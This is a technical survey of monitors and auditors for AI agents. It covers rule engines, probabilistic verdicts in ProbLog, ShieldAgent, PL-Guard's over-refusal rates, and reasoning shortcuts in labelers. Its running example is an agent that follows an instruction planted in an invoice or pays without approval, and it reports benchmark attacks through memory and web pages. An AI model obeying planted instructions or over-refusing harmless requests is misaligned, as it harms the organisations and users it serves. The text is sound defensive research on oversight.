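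These results give little reason to think that a large model would fail on Rule A, which is about as simple as ◇(A ∧ ○◇B). The case for a rule engine is stronger when an organization has many rules or rules with several branches.

Xiao and colleagues found a related effect on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with 1 to 17 constraints each. When a second language model judged each tool call against the procedure, it blocked 98 percent of the forbidden tasks, but the agent completed only 24 percent of the permitted ones. ContrAgent blocked the same share of forbidden tasks, and the agent completed 90 percent of the permitted ones. This comparison also favors the formal method, because the researchers compiled the contracts from the same published procedures that define which tasks the benchmark permits.

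A judge with more information can do better than formal rules when a violation depends on meaning. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records with safety labels, ContrAgent reached an F1 score of 91.8 percent and GPT-4o reached 74.4 percent. AgentAuditor, a Gemini 2 judge that looks up earlier cases, scored higher than both. Xiao and colleagues explain that the violations ContrAgent missed depended on meaning, which a check on tool calls can't assess.

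Alamdari and colleagues tested only judges without tools, and the strongest were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. A newer model might keep track of longer logs and more rules. A judge that could write code might turn "no payment until approval" into a short program, in effect its own rule engine, and run it on the log to get the order right every time. A person could inspect that program, but would need to check that the judge used the same one for the next log. The results don't settle whether either kind of judge would do better, and Alamdari and colleagues list monitors written by language models as future work.

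### The chance of a future violation

LTL verdicts cover only what the log already determines. Someone watching the agent at step 2 might instead want to know how likely it is to pay without approval. Dantas and colleagues note that standard temporal logics treat a property as either satisfied or not, whereas the safety of a language-model agent is probabilistic. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, similarly distinguishes checking an observed run from predicting future violations.

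TRAC's predictive version samples several possible continuations from the agent and counts how many would break a rule within the next few steps, which requires access to the running agent. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance of a violation from past logs instead.

ProbGuard first reduces each moment to a state, which is a list of true and false predicates. It then counts how often past runs moved from one state to another. This gives a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

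P(s′ | s) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k(s)),

where n(s, s′) is the number of recorded moves from s to s′, n(s) is the number of all moves out of s, and k(s) is the number of states that could follow s. Adding 1 to each count keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because no past run made it.

Suppose the accounts department has records of 97 moves from the state "large invoice read, no approval yet". In 59 of them the next state was "approved", in 9 the agent paid without approval, and in 29 nothing changed. The formula gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If approved payments are always safe, the chance x of an eventual violation satisfies

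x = 0.1 + 0.3x,

so x is about 0.14 and the chance of staying safe is about 0.86. ProbGuard intervenes when the chance of staying safe falls below a chosen threshold, so it would intervene here at a threshold of 0.9.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on a simulated household agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini. When the monitor detected a risk, it either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt.

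| Response and threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes, but mostly by sacrificing the agent's work. Warnings preserved much more of that work.

ProbGuard was also tested on a self-driving system that does not use a language model. On drives that ended safely, its false alarm rate was 0 percent at a threshold of 0.3, 75 percent at 0.5, and 100 percent at 0.7. High rates are partly unavoidable because, even if the estimates were exactly right, about 70 percent of runs that reached a state scored just below 0.7 would still end safely, so a low score can justify a warning, but an auditor can't report it as a violation.

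The estimates also depend on limited data. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 logs for each task, but their formal guarantee for household agents requires between 530 and about 100,000. The guarantee also assumes that the states contain everything relevant to the agent's future. If the accounts department left "approved" out of its predicates, the chain would estimate the same probability of a violation before and after the manager's reply, no matter how many logs were used.

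## Carrying the classifier's confidence through the rules

The Datalog and LTL engines start from facts that are already true or false. At a threshold of 0.5, an approval that scores 0.51 has the same effect on Rule A as one that scores 0.99, and a reviewer who sees only the verdict can't tell the two apart. An auditor can instead keep the scores and use them to calculate the probability of each verdict.

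### Possible worlds

ProbLog, a logic programming language, does this by attaching probabilities to facts. The example log becomes:

```
payment(5, inv1, 14000).
0.7::approves(3, inv1).
0.6::contains_instruction(1).
0.6::departs_from_task(5).
```

The payment is certain, each of the other three facts takes the labeler's score as its probability, and the Datalog rules for Rules A and B are unchanged. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) extends ProbLog so that a neural network can supply these probabilities directly.

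Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2024), in *Semirings for Probabilistic and Neuro-Symbolic Logic Programming*, set out what these numbers mean. Each uncertain fact is either true or false, so three facts have eight possible combinations. Each combination defines a possible world. To get a world's probability, ProbLog multiplies p for every fact that is true there and 1 − p for every fact that is false. Nothing is uncertain within a world, so the engine can apply the rules in the ordinary way. The probability of a verdict is then the sum over the worlds where it holds:

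P(verdict) = Σ (product of p over the true facts × product of 1 − p over the false facts)

| Approval | Instruction | Departure | Probability | Rules violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.252 | B |
| yes | yes | no | 0.168 | none |
| yes | no | yes | 0.168 | none |
| yes | no | no | 0.112 | none |
| no | yes | yes | 0.108 | A and B |
| no | yes | no | 0.072 | A |
| no | no | yes | 0.072 | A |
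| no | no | no | 0.048 | A |

The agent violated Rule A in the last four worlds, whose probabilities add up to 0.3. It violated Rule B in the first and fifth, whose probabilities add up to 0.36, or 0.6 × 0.6. The probability that it violated at least one rule is 1 − 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.552.

*On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) gives another way to read these results. If we drew 1,000 versions of the log at random, including each uncertain fact with probability equal to its score, about 360 of them would violate Rule B.

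Carrying the classifier's confidence through the rules also reduces the harm from missing facts. ProbLog gives the violation of Rule A a probability of 0.3, whereas the Datalog engine, with a threshold of 0.75, reported it without qualification. However, ProbLog treats a message that the labeler never scored as certainly not an approval.

### Applying the threshold before or after the rules

Applying a 0.5 threshold to each fact keeps only the first row of the table, which is the most probable world, and discards the other rows, which hold three-quarters of the probability. The auditor then reports that the agent violated Rule B, although the probability of a violation is only 0.36.

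The error grows with the number of conditions in a rule. Five independent facts that each score 0.6 all pass the threshold, yet the chance that all five are true is about 0.08. When a rule needs only one of several facts, thresholding can instead reject a condition that is probably met. Suppose three messages each score 0.4 as an approval of the same payment. None passes the threshold, so the auditor reports that the approval is missing. If the facts are independent, the chance that at least one message is an approval is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784.

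If the auditor applies the threshold after the rules instead, it reports neither Rule A nor Rule B as violated. It does report that the agent probably broke at least one of them, because 0.552 is above 0.5. These results are consistent, since a violation of at least one rule can be likely even when neither violation is likely on its own. So the auditor could send the log to a reviewer, but it couldn't yet say which rule the agent broke.

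### Calculating the total without listing the worlds

Every new fact doubles the number of worlds, so 30 uncertain facts produce more than a billion. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) calls listing them all infeasible for larger programs. ProbLog can instead compile a question into an arithmetic circuit, which is a graph of additions and multiplications. If a, i and d are the scores for the approval, the instruction and the departure, the circuit for "at least one violation" calculates

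(1 − a) + a × i × d = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.552.

The first term covers the worlds without an approval. The second covers those where the manager approved the payment but the agent violated Rule B. No world belongs to both groups, so the circuit can add the two terms. Adding the probabilities of the two violations directly would give 0.3 + 0.36 = 0.66, which double-counts the world where the agent broke both rules.

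Compiling the circuit takes the most computation. Derkinderen and colleagues note that the underlying counting problem is #P-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for every case. But an auditor can reuse a finished circuit with new scores, in time proportional to the circuit's size. If the manager later confirms the approval, the auditor sets a to 1 and gets 0.36 without recompiling.

The circuit itself can grow exponentially, as Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) warn in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. They also describe algorithms that calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability and gradually tighten them. These suit an auditor that only needs to check whether a probability exceeds 0.5, because it can stop as soon as both bounds are on the same side of 0.5.

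### Facts that depend on each other

Multiplying 0.6 by 0.6 assumes that the two facts in Rule B are independent, meaning that finding an instruction in the invoice would not change the chance that the payment departs from the task. This is implausible, because attackers plant instructions to cause such departures. The two scores also come from the same labeler, which might misread both steps for the same reason. According to *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), most practical neuro-symbolic systems that predict with probabilities assume independence, largely because it simplifies the calculation.

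The scores alone determine only a range. Kreinovich and Baral (2016), in *On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic*, derive the limits, known as the Fréchet inequalities. Two facts can't both be true more often than either one is, so the probability for Rule B is at most 0.6. Each fact is false with probability 0.4, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 0.8, and the chance that both are true is at least 0.2.

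The probability of at least one violation has a wider range, from 0.3 to 0.9. It is 0.3 if Rule B is violated with probability 0.2 and only when Rule A is violated too. It is 0.9 if Rule B is violated with probability 0.6 and never together with Rule A.

| Verdict | If the facts are independent | With no assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A violated | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rule B violated | 0.36 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
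| At least one violated | 0.552 | 0.3 to 0.9 |

Both ranges include 0.5, so the independence assumption determines which side of the threshold these two verdicts fall on. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) uses such bounds when no model of the dependence is defensible. An auditor could report the range to show a reviewer how much the single number depends on assuming independence.

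Extra information narrows the range. If past cases showed that 80 percent of payments made after a planted instruction departed from the task, the probability for Rule B would be 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) presents Praline, a version of Datalog that accepts partial information about such correlations. Praline treats the probability of each combination of related facts as an unknown, turns what the user specifies into constraints, and searches for the lowest and highest probabilities of the verdict that satisfy them.

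In Praline's toy medical example, a patient with chest pain has a 3 percent chance of an abnormal heart trace and a 2 percent chance of a high level of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. If the troponin level is high, the chance of an abnormal trace rises to 90 percent. Treating the two results as independent gives a 0.07 percent probability of heart disease, whereas Praline gives a range of 1.5 to 2.1 percent. This assumption can therefore make a rule with several conditions look more than 20 times less likely to apply than it is, though the numbers here are illustrative.

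Treating approvals as independent can make a violation look far too likely in a long log. Suppose an agent makes ten large payments, each after a conditional "go ahead" that the classifier scores 0.7 as an approval. If the only doubt is whether a conditional yes counts as approval, the answer is the same for all ten, so there is a 0.3 chance that every payment is a violation and a 0.7 chance that none is. Assuming independence would instead put the chance of at least one violation at 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97.

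Marra and colleagues point out that independence is a modeling choice, because a program can make facts depend on a shared cause. In ProbLog, the ten payments could share one uncertain fact:

```
0.7::conditional_yes_counts.
approves(M, I) :- conditional_yes(M, I), conditional_yes_counts.
```

The 0.7 now represents only the unsettled policy question. But someone has to notice the shared cause first, because the labeler outputs only ten separate scores.

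### What fuzzy logic does with the same scores

Fuzzy logic also calculates with numbers between 0 and 1, but treats them as degrees of truth. A score of 0.7 would mean the manager's reply was an approval to degree 0.7, which reasonably describes a conditional yes. In ProbLog, the reply either is an approval or isn't, and 0.7 is the chance that it is.

There are several fuzzy versions of "and". For the two facts in Rule B, each scored 0.6, they give different answers:

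| Operator | Formula | Result | Meaning if the scores are probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (Gödel) | min(p, q) | 0.6 | The highest possible probability |
| Product | p × q | 0.36 | The probability if the facts are independent |
| Łukasiewicz | max(p + q − 1, 0) | 0.2 | The lowest possible probability |

*Probabilistic Approximate Logic and its Implementation in the Logical Imagination Engine* (2019) uses the minimum and Łukasiewicz operators to calculate bounds, because independent formulas are rare in practice. At a threshold of 0.5, an auditor that used the minimum would report Rule B as violated, but one that used the product or the Łukasiewicz operator would not. The gap between the results widens when a rule has more conditions. For five facts that each score 0.8, the minimum is 0.8, the product is about 0.33 and the Łukasiewicz result is 0.

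Fuzzy operators are quick to calculate, but they combine only the scores, regardless of what the facts mean. "Approved and not approved" is impossible, yet scores of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.3 with the minimum and 0.21 with the product. The Łukasiewicz operator correctly gives 0, but it gives 0.4 instead of 0.7 when a rule mentions the same approval twice. Possible worlds avoid both mistakes because each fact has only one truth value in each world.

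The Łukasiewicz operator has a practical advantage in probabilistic soft logic, which gives rules weights and looks for the truth values that minimize the rules' total weighted violation. Kreinovich and Baral prove that this operator is the only convex one within the Fréchet limits, and convexity makes the search efficient.

### Weighted rules in ShieldAgent

Weights are useful when the rules themselves are in doubt, for instance because a language model extracted them from a long document. *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses them in a monitor for agents that browse the web. GPT-4o extracts rules from regulations and company handbooks, converts them into finite-trace LTL, rewrites the vague ones and merges duplicates. ShieldAgent then groups the rules into probabilistic circuits by the action they govern, so an attempt to delete data triggers only the rules related to deletion.

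When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent first decides whether each fact about the situation is true or false. It can search the agent's history, put yes-or-no questions to a model or call a content-moderation tool. This means that the labeler's confidence never reaches the rules. The probabilities in ShieldAgent come from the rules' weights, which it combines using Markov logic:

P(world) = e^(total weight of the rules satisfied in that world) / Z

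Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. ShieldAgent compares the probability of the world in which the agent takes the action with that of an otherwise identical world in which it doesn't. ShieldAgent allows the action if the first probability minus the second is at least ε, a tolerance that the user sets.

Suppose Rule A is the only rule, its weight is 2, and ShieldAgent has recorded no approval. The world with the payment satisfies no rules, so its term is e⁰ = 1. The world without the payment satisfies Rule A, so its term is e² ≈ 7.4. Dividing each term by their sum gives probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. The difference is 0.12 − 0.88 = −0.76, so ShieldAgent blocks the payment at a tolerance of 0. If it had recorded an approval, both worlds would satisfy the rule, the difference would be 0, and the payment would go ahead. The result would be the same whether the approval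 scored 0.51 or 0.99.

ShieldAgent learns the weights from actions labeled safe or unsafe. Chen and colleagues argue that some extracted rules are inaccurate or less important than others, so treating them all as absolute could cause many false alarms. But a low weight can also let a real violation pass. If training gave Rule A a weight of 0.3, the difference for an unapproved payment would be −0.15, and a user with a tolerance of −0.2 would let it through. That may be sensible for a rule that a language model probably misread, but not for a requirement that the organization means literally. ShieldAgent also lists the rules that the agent violated, so an auditor could report those violations regardless of the weighted verdict.

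To test the system, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,110 agent logs from six web environments, including a shopping site, a forum and the coding platform GitLab. Half of the logs contain a violation, according to the breakdown by environment. The researchers produced the violations by attacking an agent through either its memory or the web pages it visited. The figures below are averages over the two kinds of attack.

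| Method | Accuracy | False alarms | Violated rules identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 75% | 7% | 32% |
| GPT-4o checking every rule in turn | 82% | 17% | 72% |
| GuardAgent, an earlier guard for agents | 83% | 13% | 63% |
| ShieldAgent | 91% | 5% | 90% |

ShieldAgent's accuracy is about eight percentage points higher than GuardAgent's. The 11.3 percent improvement in the paper's abstract is apparently a relative gain over checking every rule in turn. ShieldAgent also used 65 percent fewer GPT-4o queries than that method, because it checks only the rules relevant to each action.

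The results don't show how much the weights contributed, since ShieldAgent also uses specially trained models, search tools and a memory of earlier checks. The attacks were also designed to break rules that the extraction step had found, so the benchmark is a weak test of how ShieldAgent handles requirements that extraction missed. On three existing benchmarks, ShieldAgent's accuracy was 87 to 94 percent, ahead of the other methods on each. According to a caption, the category figures for one of the three, AgentHarm, were "slightly perturbed" by 0.1, but the caption gives no reason.

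Chen and colleagues also let ShieldAgent give feedback to an agent while the agent worked. The share of completed GitLab tasks that complied with policy rose from 23 to 51 percent. That was the largest improvement in any environment, but the agent still broke a rule in nearly half of the GitLab tasks it completed.

### PL-Guard and the strongest rule

PL-Guard carries the labeler's confidence into the rules by passing its token-based scores to ProbLog, which calculates the probability of each rule's conclusion. Some rules define harmful help, and others define over-refusal, meaning a refusal to answer a harmless request. If the probability for any harmful-help rule is above 0.5, PL-Guard recommends that the chatbot refuse or rewrite its reply. Otherwise, if the probability for any over-refusal rule is above 0.5, it recommends answering helpfully. If neither applies, it recommends keeping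 the reply.

In one test, a user asked how to blow up a balloon and the chatbot refused. The labeler assigned probabilities of 0.867 to "the reply refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is benign". ProbLog assumed the two were independent and multiplied them to get 0.539, just enough for PL-Guard to recommend a helpful answer. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from 0.488 to 0.621, so the recommendation depended slightly on it.

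When the labeler is badly wrong, the method of combining scores may not matter. In the request for another person's official record, ProbLog combined the labeler's two low scores into a 0.006 probability of harmful help. Even taking the minimum of the two scores, the most cautious way to combine them, would have given only 0.060.

Chatterji and colleagues compared PL-Guard with three alternatives on XSTest, a benchmark of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts. All four used Phi-3, a 2024 model, to write replies, and a Qwen model scored the replies.

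| Method | Harmful help on unsafe prompts | Over-refusal on safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy included in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| LLM judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

Compared with the LLM judge, PL-Guard reduced harmful replies from 12 to one but increased over-refusals from 13 to 36. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a harmful reply is than an unnecessary refusal. The numbers also depend on the scoring method. A search for phrases typical of refusals put PL-Guard's over-refusal rate at 34.0 percent instead of 14.4 percent.

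These results also don't show that keeping the scores helps. None of the three alternatives applied PL-Guard's rules to the same scores after converting them to yes or no at a 0.5 threshold, the comparison that would isolate the effect. Because the chatbot rewrites its reply after PL-Guard's recommendation, the figures measure the rewritten replies as well as the verdicts. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot may ignore the recommendation.

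The four versions of PL-Guard's policy, with 4 to 24 predicates, also differed in their number of rules:

| Predicates | Rules for harmful help | Rules for over-refusal | Harmful help | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| 16 | 8 | 5 | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| 24 | 14 | 7 | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard acts on the strongest single rule rather than on the probability that at least one applies, because that probability rises with the number of rules. In the running example, the strongest violation is Rule B at 0.36, so an auditor that worked like PL-Guard would take no action. An auditor that used the combined probability of 0.552 would flag the log, although neither rule has strong support. If 14 independent rules each had a probability of only 0.05, the chance that at least one applied would be 0.51. A reply could then fail just because someone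 had divided the policy into more rules.

The combined probability still correctly measures how likely it is that something went wrong, provided that the scores are calibrated and the program represents their dependence correctly. Basing the verdict on the strongest rule alone makes it less sensitive to small errors in many scores, but can miss a case where several moderate suspicions together make a problem likely.

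This choice matters more for agent logs, which may contain hundreds of actions, than for PL-Guard's tests, which cover one prompt and one reply at a time. If an agent made 200 payments and each had an independent 1 percent chance of being unapproved, the chance of at least one violation would be 87 percent, but the highest chance for any single payment would be 1 percent.

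## Training the classifier through the rules

An organization may know the verdicts of its past audits without knowing which facts decided them. The accounts department might have a thousand old logs that reviewers marked as violating Rule B or not, but no record of which invoices contained an instruction or which payments departed from the assigned task. An ordinary classifier can't learn to identify those two facts from these logs, because it needs a correct answer for each fact. But a probabilistic rule engine calculates the verdict's probability from the labeler's scores, so a training program can trace an error in the verdict back to each score and correct it. Researchers call this end-to-end training.

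### How a verdict corrects the scores

Let p₁ be the score for "the invoice contains an instruction" and p₂ the score for "the payment departs from the task". If the two facts are independent, the probability that the agent violated Rule B is

P = p₁ × p₂.

The derivative of P with respect to p₁ is p₂. With p₂ at 0.6, raising p₁ by 0.01 raises P by 0.006.

Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is −ln P when the reviewer found a violation and −ln(1 − P) when the reviewer found none. The derivative of the loss with respect to p₁ is then

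−p₂ / P = −1 / p₁ after a violation, and

p₂ / (1 − P) otherwise.

When both scores are 0.6, the derivative of the loss with respect to p₁ is −1.67 after a violation and 0.94 otherwise. Training moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss, so p₁ rises after a violation and falls otherwise. Training does this by changing the labeler's weights. For a probe with activations x, the derivative of p₁ with respect to the weights is p₁(1 − p₁)x. Multiplying this by the derivative of the loss with respect to p₁ gives the gradient used to update the weights.

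When the two scores differ, training corrects them by different amounts. Suppose p₁ is 0.9, p₂ is 0.2 and the reviewer found no violation. The derivatives are 0.24 for p₁ and 1.10 for p₂, so training mostly lowers p₂, which was already low. This is sensible if the second fact was the missing one. If the first fact was missing and the second was present, training reinforces the labeler's mistake.

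The same method works for longer rules, because ProbLog's circuits consist of additions and multiplications, which are easy to differentiate. The method fails if the auditor applies a threshold to the scores before applying the rules. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, moving a score from 0.60 to 0.61 doesn't change the verdict, so the derivative is zero.

### Rules built in, or rules as a penalty

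A developer can also use rules during training and leave them out of the finished system. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) presents software that supports both this design and one that builds the rules into the system. In the paper's example, an alarm should sound if there is a burglary or an earthquake. When the rule is built in, neural networks estimate the chances of a burglary and an earthquake, and the software uses the rule to calculate the chance of an alarm. When the rule is used only in training, another network learns to predict the alarm directly and is penalized for predictions that disagree with the rule.

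The designs were compared on two standard tasks with images of handwritten digits. One was to judge whether a small Sudoku was valid, and the other was to add two numbers after training with only the sums as labels.

| Use of the rules | Sudoku, average precision | One-digit addition, accuracy | Four-digit addition, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in | 99.7% | 97.9% | 91.8% |
| Penalty | 52.7% | 97.3% | 0.04% |
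| No rules | 52.7% | 97.5% | 0.0% |

A network with the rules built in only has to recognize digits, which is no harder in a long number than in a short one, while a network trained with a penalty must also learn to add. Derkinderen and colleagues did not tune the weight of the penalty, and they say that the experiments demonstrate the software and are not definitive.

The choice of logic also mattered. Built-in rules reached 97.9 percent on one-digit addition with the product version of "and", but only 0.9 percent with the Łukasiewicz version. The Łukasiewicz version gives 0 for scores of 0.4 and 0.5, and still gives 0 after a small change to either, so training often gets no signal for how to adjust the scores.

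A penalty adds no computation after training, because the finished network runs without the rules. Running without them is a serious drawback for an auditor, since the network could report a violation of Rule B while scoring both of the rule's conditions near zero, and no derivation would connect the facts to the verdict.

### Experiments on sensor data

In 2018, DeepProbLog's developers used this kind of training to teach a network to recognize handwritten digits, using the digits' sums as labels. Other researchers then applied DeepProbLog to sensor recordings, where labeling every second is expensive but people can often say when something important happened. Roig Vilamala, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Complex Event Processing*, give the example of city microphones, where repeated gunshots mark the start of a shooting and sirens mark its end. Their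 rules use the event calculus, a logic for describing how events start and end situations.

The test audio consisted of short recordings from ten classes of urban sound, joined together. The task was to detect when the same sound occurred twice within a window of two to five seconds. A neural network classified each second of audio, and DeepProbLog passed errors in the detected patterns back to the network through the rules. A second system replaced the rules with another neural network. Neither system received labels for individual sounds.

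With a two-second window, the hybrid identified 64 percent of the sounds and 52 percent of the patterns, compared with 7 and 18 percent for the purely neural system. With a five-second window, the hybrid identified 61 and 45 percent. The comparison of patterns is fairer because nothing in the purely neural system linked its intermediate outputs to the names of the sounds, so its accuracy on sounds would be expected to fall near the 10 percent from guessing. The purely neural system was also a simple feedforward network, with no memory designed for sequences.

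*Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream* (Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues, 2021) describes a second version, which used general rules for sequences and 1,000 training examples. Its accuracy on patterns fell from 87 percent with a two-second window to 76, 71 and 64 percent as the window grew to five seconds. A longer window contains more sounds, and a mistake about any of them can produce a wrong pattern.

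The 2021 experiments also tested wrong training labels, which matter to auditors because reviewers make mistakes. Replacing 20 percent of the labels with random ones did little harm. At 40 percent or more, some runs still trained well but others failed badly. But reviewers' mistakes are rarely random. If reviewers always overlooked instructions written in a foreign language, the labeler would learn to overlook them too.

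*An Empirical Evaluation of Neural and Neuro-symbolic Approaches* (Han and Srivastava, 2024) compared event detectors on five-minute sequences of sound and smartwatch data. One target was eating without having washed hands in the previous two minutes, which has the same form as Rule A with a time limit. In one system, a neural network recognized nine actions, such as washing and eating, and a finite-state machine applied the rules. Its average F1 score was 0.87, against 0.46 for the best purely neural detector, even though the neural detectors were trained on 10,000 sequences.

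That result supports using explicit rules but not end-to-end training, because Han and Srivastava trained the action classifier on labeled actions. It recognized 91 percent of them. The same state machines also generated the test's answer key, so only classifier errors could lower the hybrid's score. Even so, the hybrid found just 28 percent of the cases in which someone left the restroom without washing their hands. Han and Srivastava suggest that misreading a single action was enough to miss a case.

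Later work has made the method faster. Roig Vilamala and colleagues found their 2021 system slower than a neural one, mainly because it had to build the circuits. Once a circuit is built, the original DeepProbLog takes about 35 milliseconds to add a pair of two-digit numbers, and DeepLog takes about 0.04 milliseconds on the same kind of processor. Larger problems are still slow. DeepLog takes about 54 milliseconds to do four-digit addition, even on a graphics processor. Other researchers have asked whether a network trained this way learns the intended facts.

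### Right verdicts from wrong facts

A labeler trained only on verdicts can learn the wrong facts and still get every verdict right. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on this problem, known as a reasoning shortcut. In Rule B, p₁ × p₂ equals p₂ × p₁, so a network that reads the whole log and outputs both scores can swap them without affecting the loss.

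| What happened | Correct facts | Facts after the swap | Verdict in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction, payment departs from the task | Both | Both | Violated |
| Planted instruction, agent ignores it | Instruction | Departure | Not violated |
| Clean invoice, payment departs from the task | Departure | Instruction | Not violated |
| Clean invoice, payment follows the task | Neither | Neither | Not violated |

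In a real violation both facts are true, so the swap is hard to notice, but each score in the witness is attached to the wrong fact. If the labeler reports 0.95 for the instruction and 0.55 for the departure, a reviewer will check the payment, when the doubt is about the invoice. In the second row, the auditor correctly clears the agent but reports a clean invoice and a suspicious payment, so the organization doesn't learn that someone tried to attack it.

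When a rule needs only one of several facts, a classifier trained through it can report the wrong fact even when its positive verdict is correct. In Marconato and colleagues' main example, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If the network confuses the two, the car still stops correctly for a pedestrian, but the network reports a red light as the reason.

A swapped predicate causes new errors when someone reuses it. Suppose the accounts department adds Rule C, which requires a report on every document that contains an instruction to the agent. The swapped labeler would miss the attack in the second row and report the harmless invoice in the third. Marconato and colleagues imagine the confused driving system in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, where it would drive on when there were pedestrians in the road. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based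 Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) warns of similar harm to debugging and to formal verification, which proves properties of a system in terms of its predicates.

More training doesn't remove these shortcuts. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), each one is an optimum of the training objective, so ordinary gradient training can't escape it. More data doesn't help either if the rules are ambiguous. Rule B requires both facts in the first row but allows any of three combinations in each of the other three rows. That leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to read the four situations that are consistent with the rule, only one of which is correct.

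Gaps in the data allow further mistakes. If every incorrect payment in the old logs followed a planted instruction, the labeler could mark every invoice as containing one and still match all the verdicts. It would later wrongly classify an agent that paid the wrong supplier by mistake as having followed an attacker's instruction.

The audio experiments largely avoided this problem because each class of sound had its own pattern label. From a label for repeated sirens, the network can learn which sound is a siren. If the labels had indicated only that some sound was repeated, the network could have swapped the class names and still matched the labels.

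### Ways to recover the intended facts

Training on several rules that share predicates removes some of the ambiguity. Adding verdicts on Rule C to those on Rule B reduces the 26 wrong readings to three, all of which concern whether the payment departed from the task when the invoice was clean. Another rule that tests only whether the payment departed from the task would eliminate those three. However, a verdict on a rule with one predicate is a label for that predicate, so reviewers would be doing the labeling that end-to-end training was supposed to avoid.

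Less direct combinations can require fewer labels, but it is easy to misjudge whether they are sufficient. Marconato and colleagues discuss a network that learns digits from two examples, the pair 4 and 5 and the pair 3 and 2. Giving the network both the sum and the product of each pair does not rule out every wrong reading, although they say it does, because reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gives a sum of 9 and a product of 20.

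Software can check for such symmetries. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the search for alternative readings as a constraint problem. Marconato and colleagues also describe a program, countrss, that estimates the number of shortcuts before training. An auditor could run such a check whenever the rules change.

Restricting what the labeler sees can also help. If the score for the instruction depends only on the invoice, and the score for the departure depends only on the task and the payment, the network can't swap the two. With examples of all four situations, Rule B then has only one consistent yes-or-no reading. This works when each fact has its own part of the log. It would not separate "approves the payment" from "sets a condition", because both come from the same message.

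The most direct way to prevent shortcuts is to label some of the steps. Marconato and colleagues summarize experiments in which labels for individual facts prevented all shortcuts on benchmarks with digits and simple shapes, but not on dashcam images from real driving. In the worst case, people must label every combination of facts, because a flexible network can fit the labeled combinations and get the rest wrong.

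*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the number of labels needed by comparing each input with a few labeled examples, called prototypes. If examples of the same concept form separate clusters in the network's internal representation, one prototype per concept can remove as many shortcuts as full labeling. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* also uses one labeled image of each digit. One example is unlikely to be enough for approvals in office messages, which vary much more than handwritten sevens. Prototypes also did not prevent every shortcut on the dashcam images.

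An ensemble can reveal any ambiguity that remains. The bears method trains several labelers, usually five to ten, and encourages them to find different ways of labeling the facts that still fit the verdicts. The labelers agree on facts that the verdicts determine and disagree on the others. Suppose an agent ignored a planted instruction. A correct labeler scores the instruction 1 and the departure 0, while a labeler that swaps the two facts scores them 0 and 1. Both facts then average 0.5, so the reviewer can see that neither label should be trusted.

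The auditor must apply the rules to each labeler separately. Multiplying the two averages would give a 0.25 probability of a violation, even though both labelers rule one out. Marconato and colleagues report that asking people to label the facts on which the labelers disagree most reduces shortcuts with fewer labels than conventional methods of choosing examples. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the labelers may have learned the same wrong reading.

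### Whether this works for AI agents

None of the auditors and monitors for AI agents in the earlier sections trains its labeler through explicit rules. PrefixGuard comes closest, because it trains on the outcomes of whole runs, but no written policy connects its event types to those outcomes. The evidence for training through rules therefore comes from tasks involving sounds, digits and images.

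The calculation would also work for agents. PL-Guard's token-based score is differentiable, so an auditor that can change the language model's weights could train the model on verdicts. A language model also has an advantage over the networks in these experiments, because pre-training has already taught it something about what "contains an instruction" means. Marconato and colleagues think this may prevent some shortcuts, but they cite evidence that large models still misidentify basic concepts.

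Long logs would make the training harder. If an agent reads 20 documents and then makes 10 payments, Rule B applies to 200 document-payment pairs, and a verdict of "violated" doesn't show which pair was responsible.

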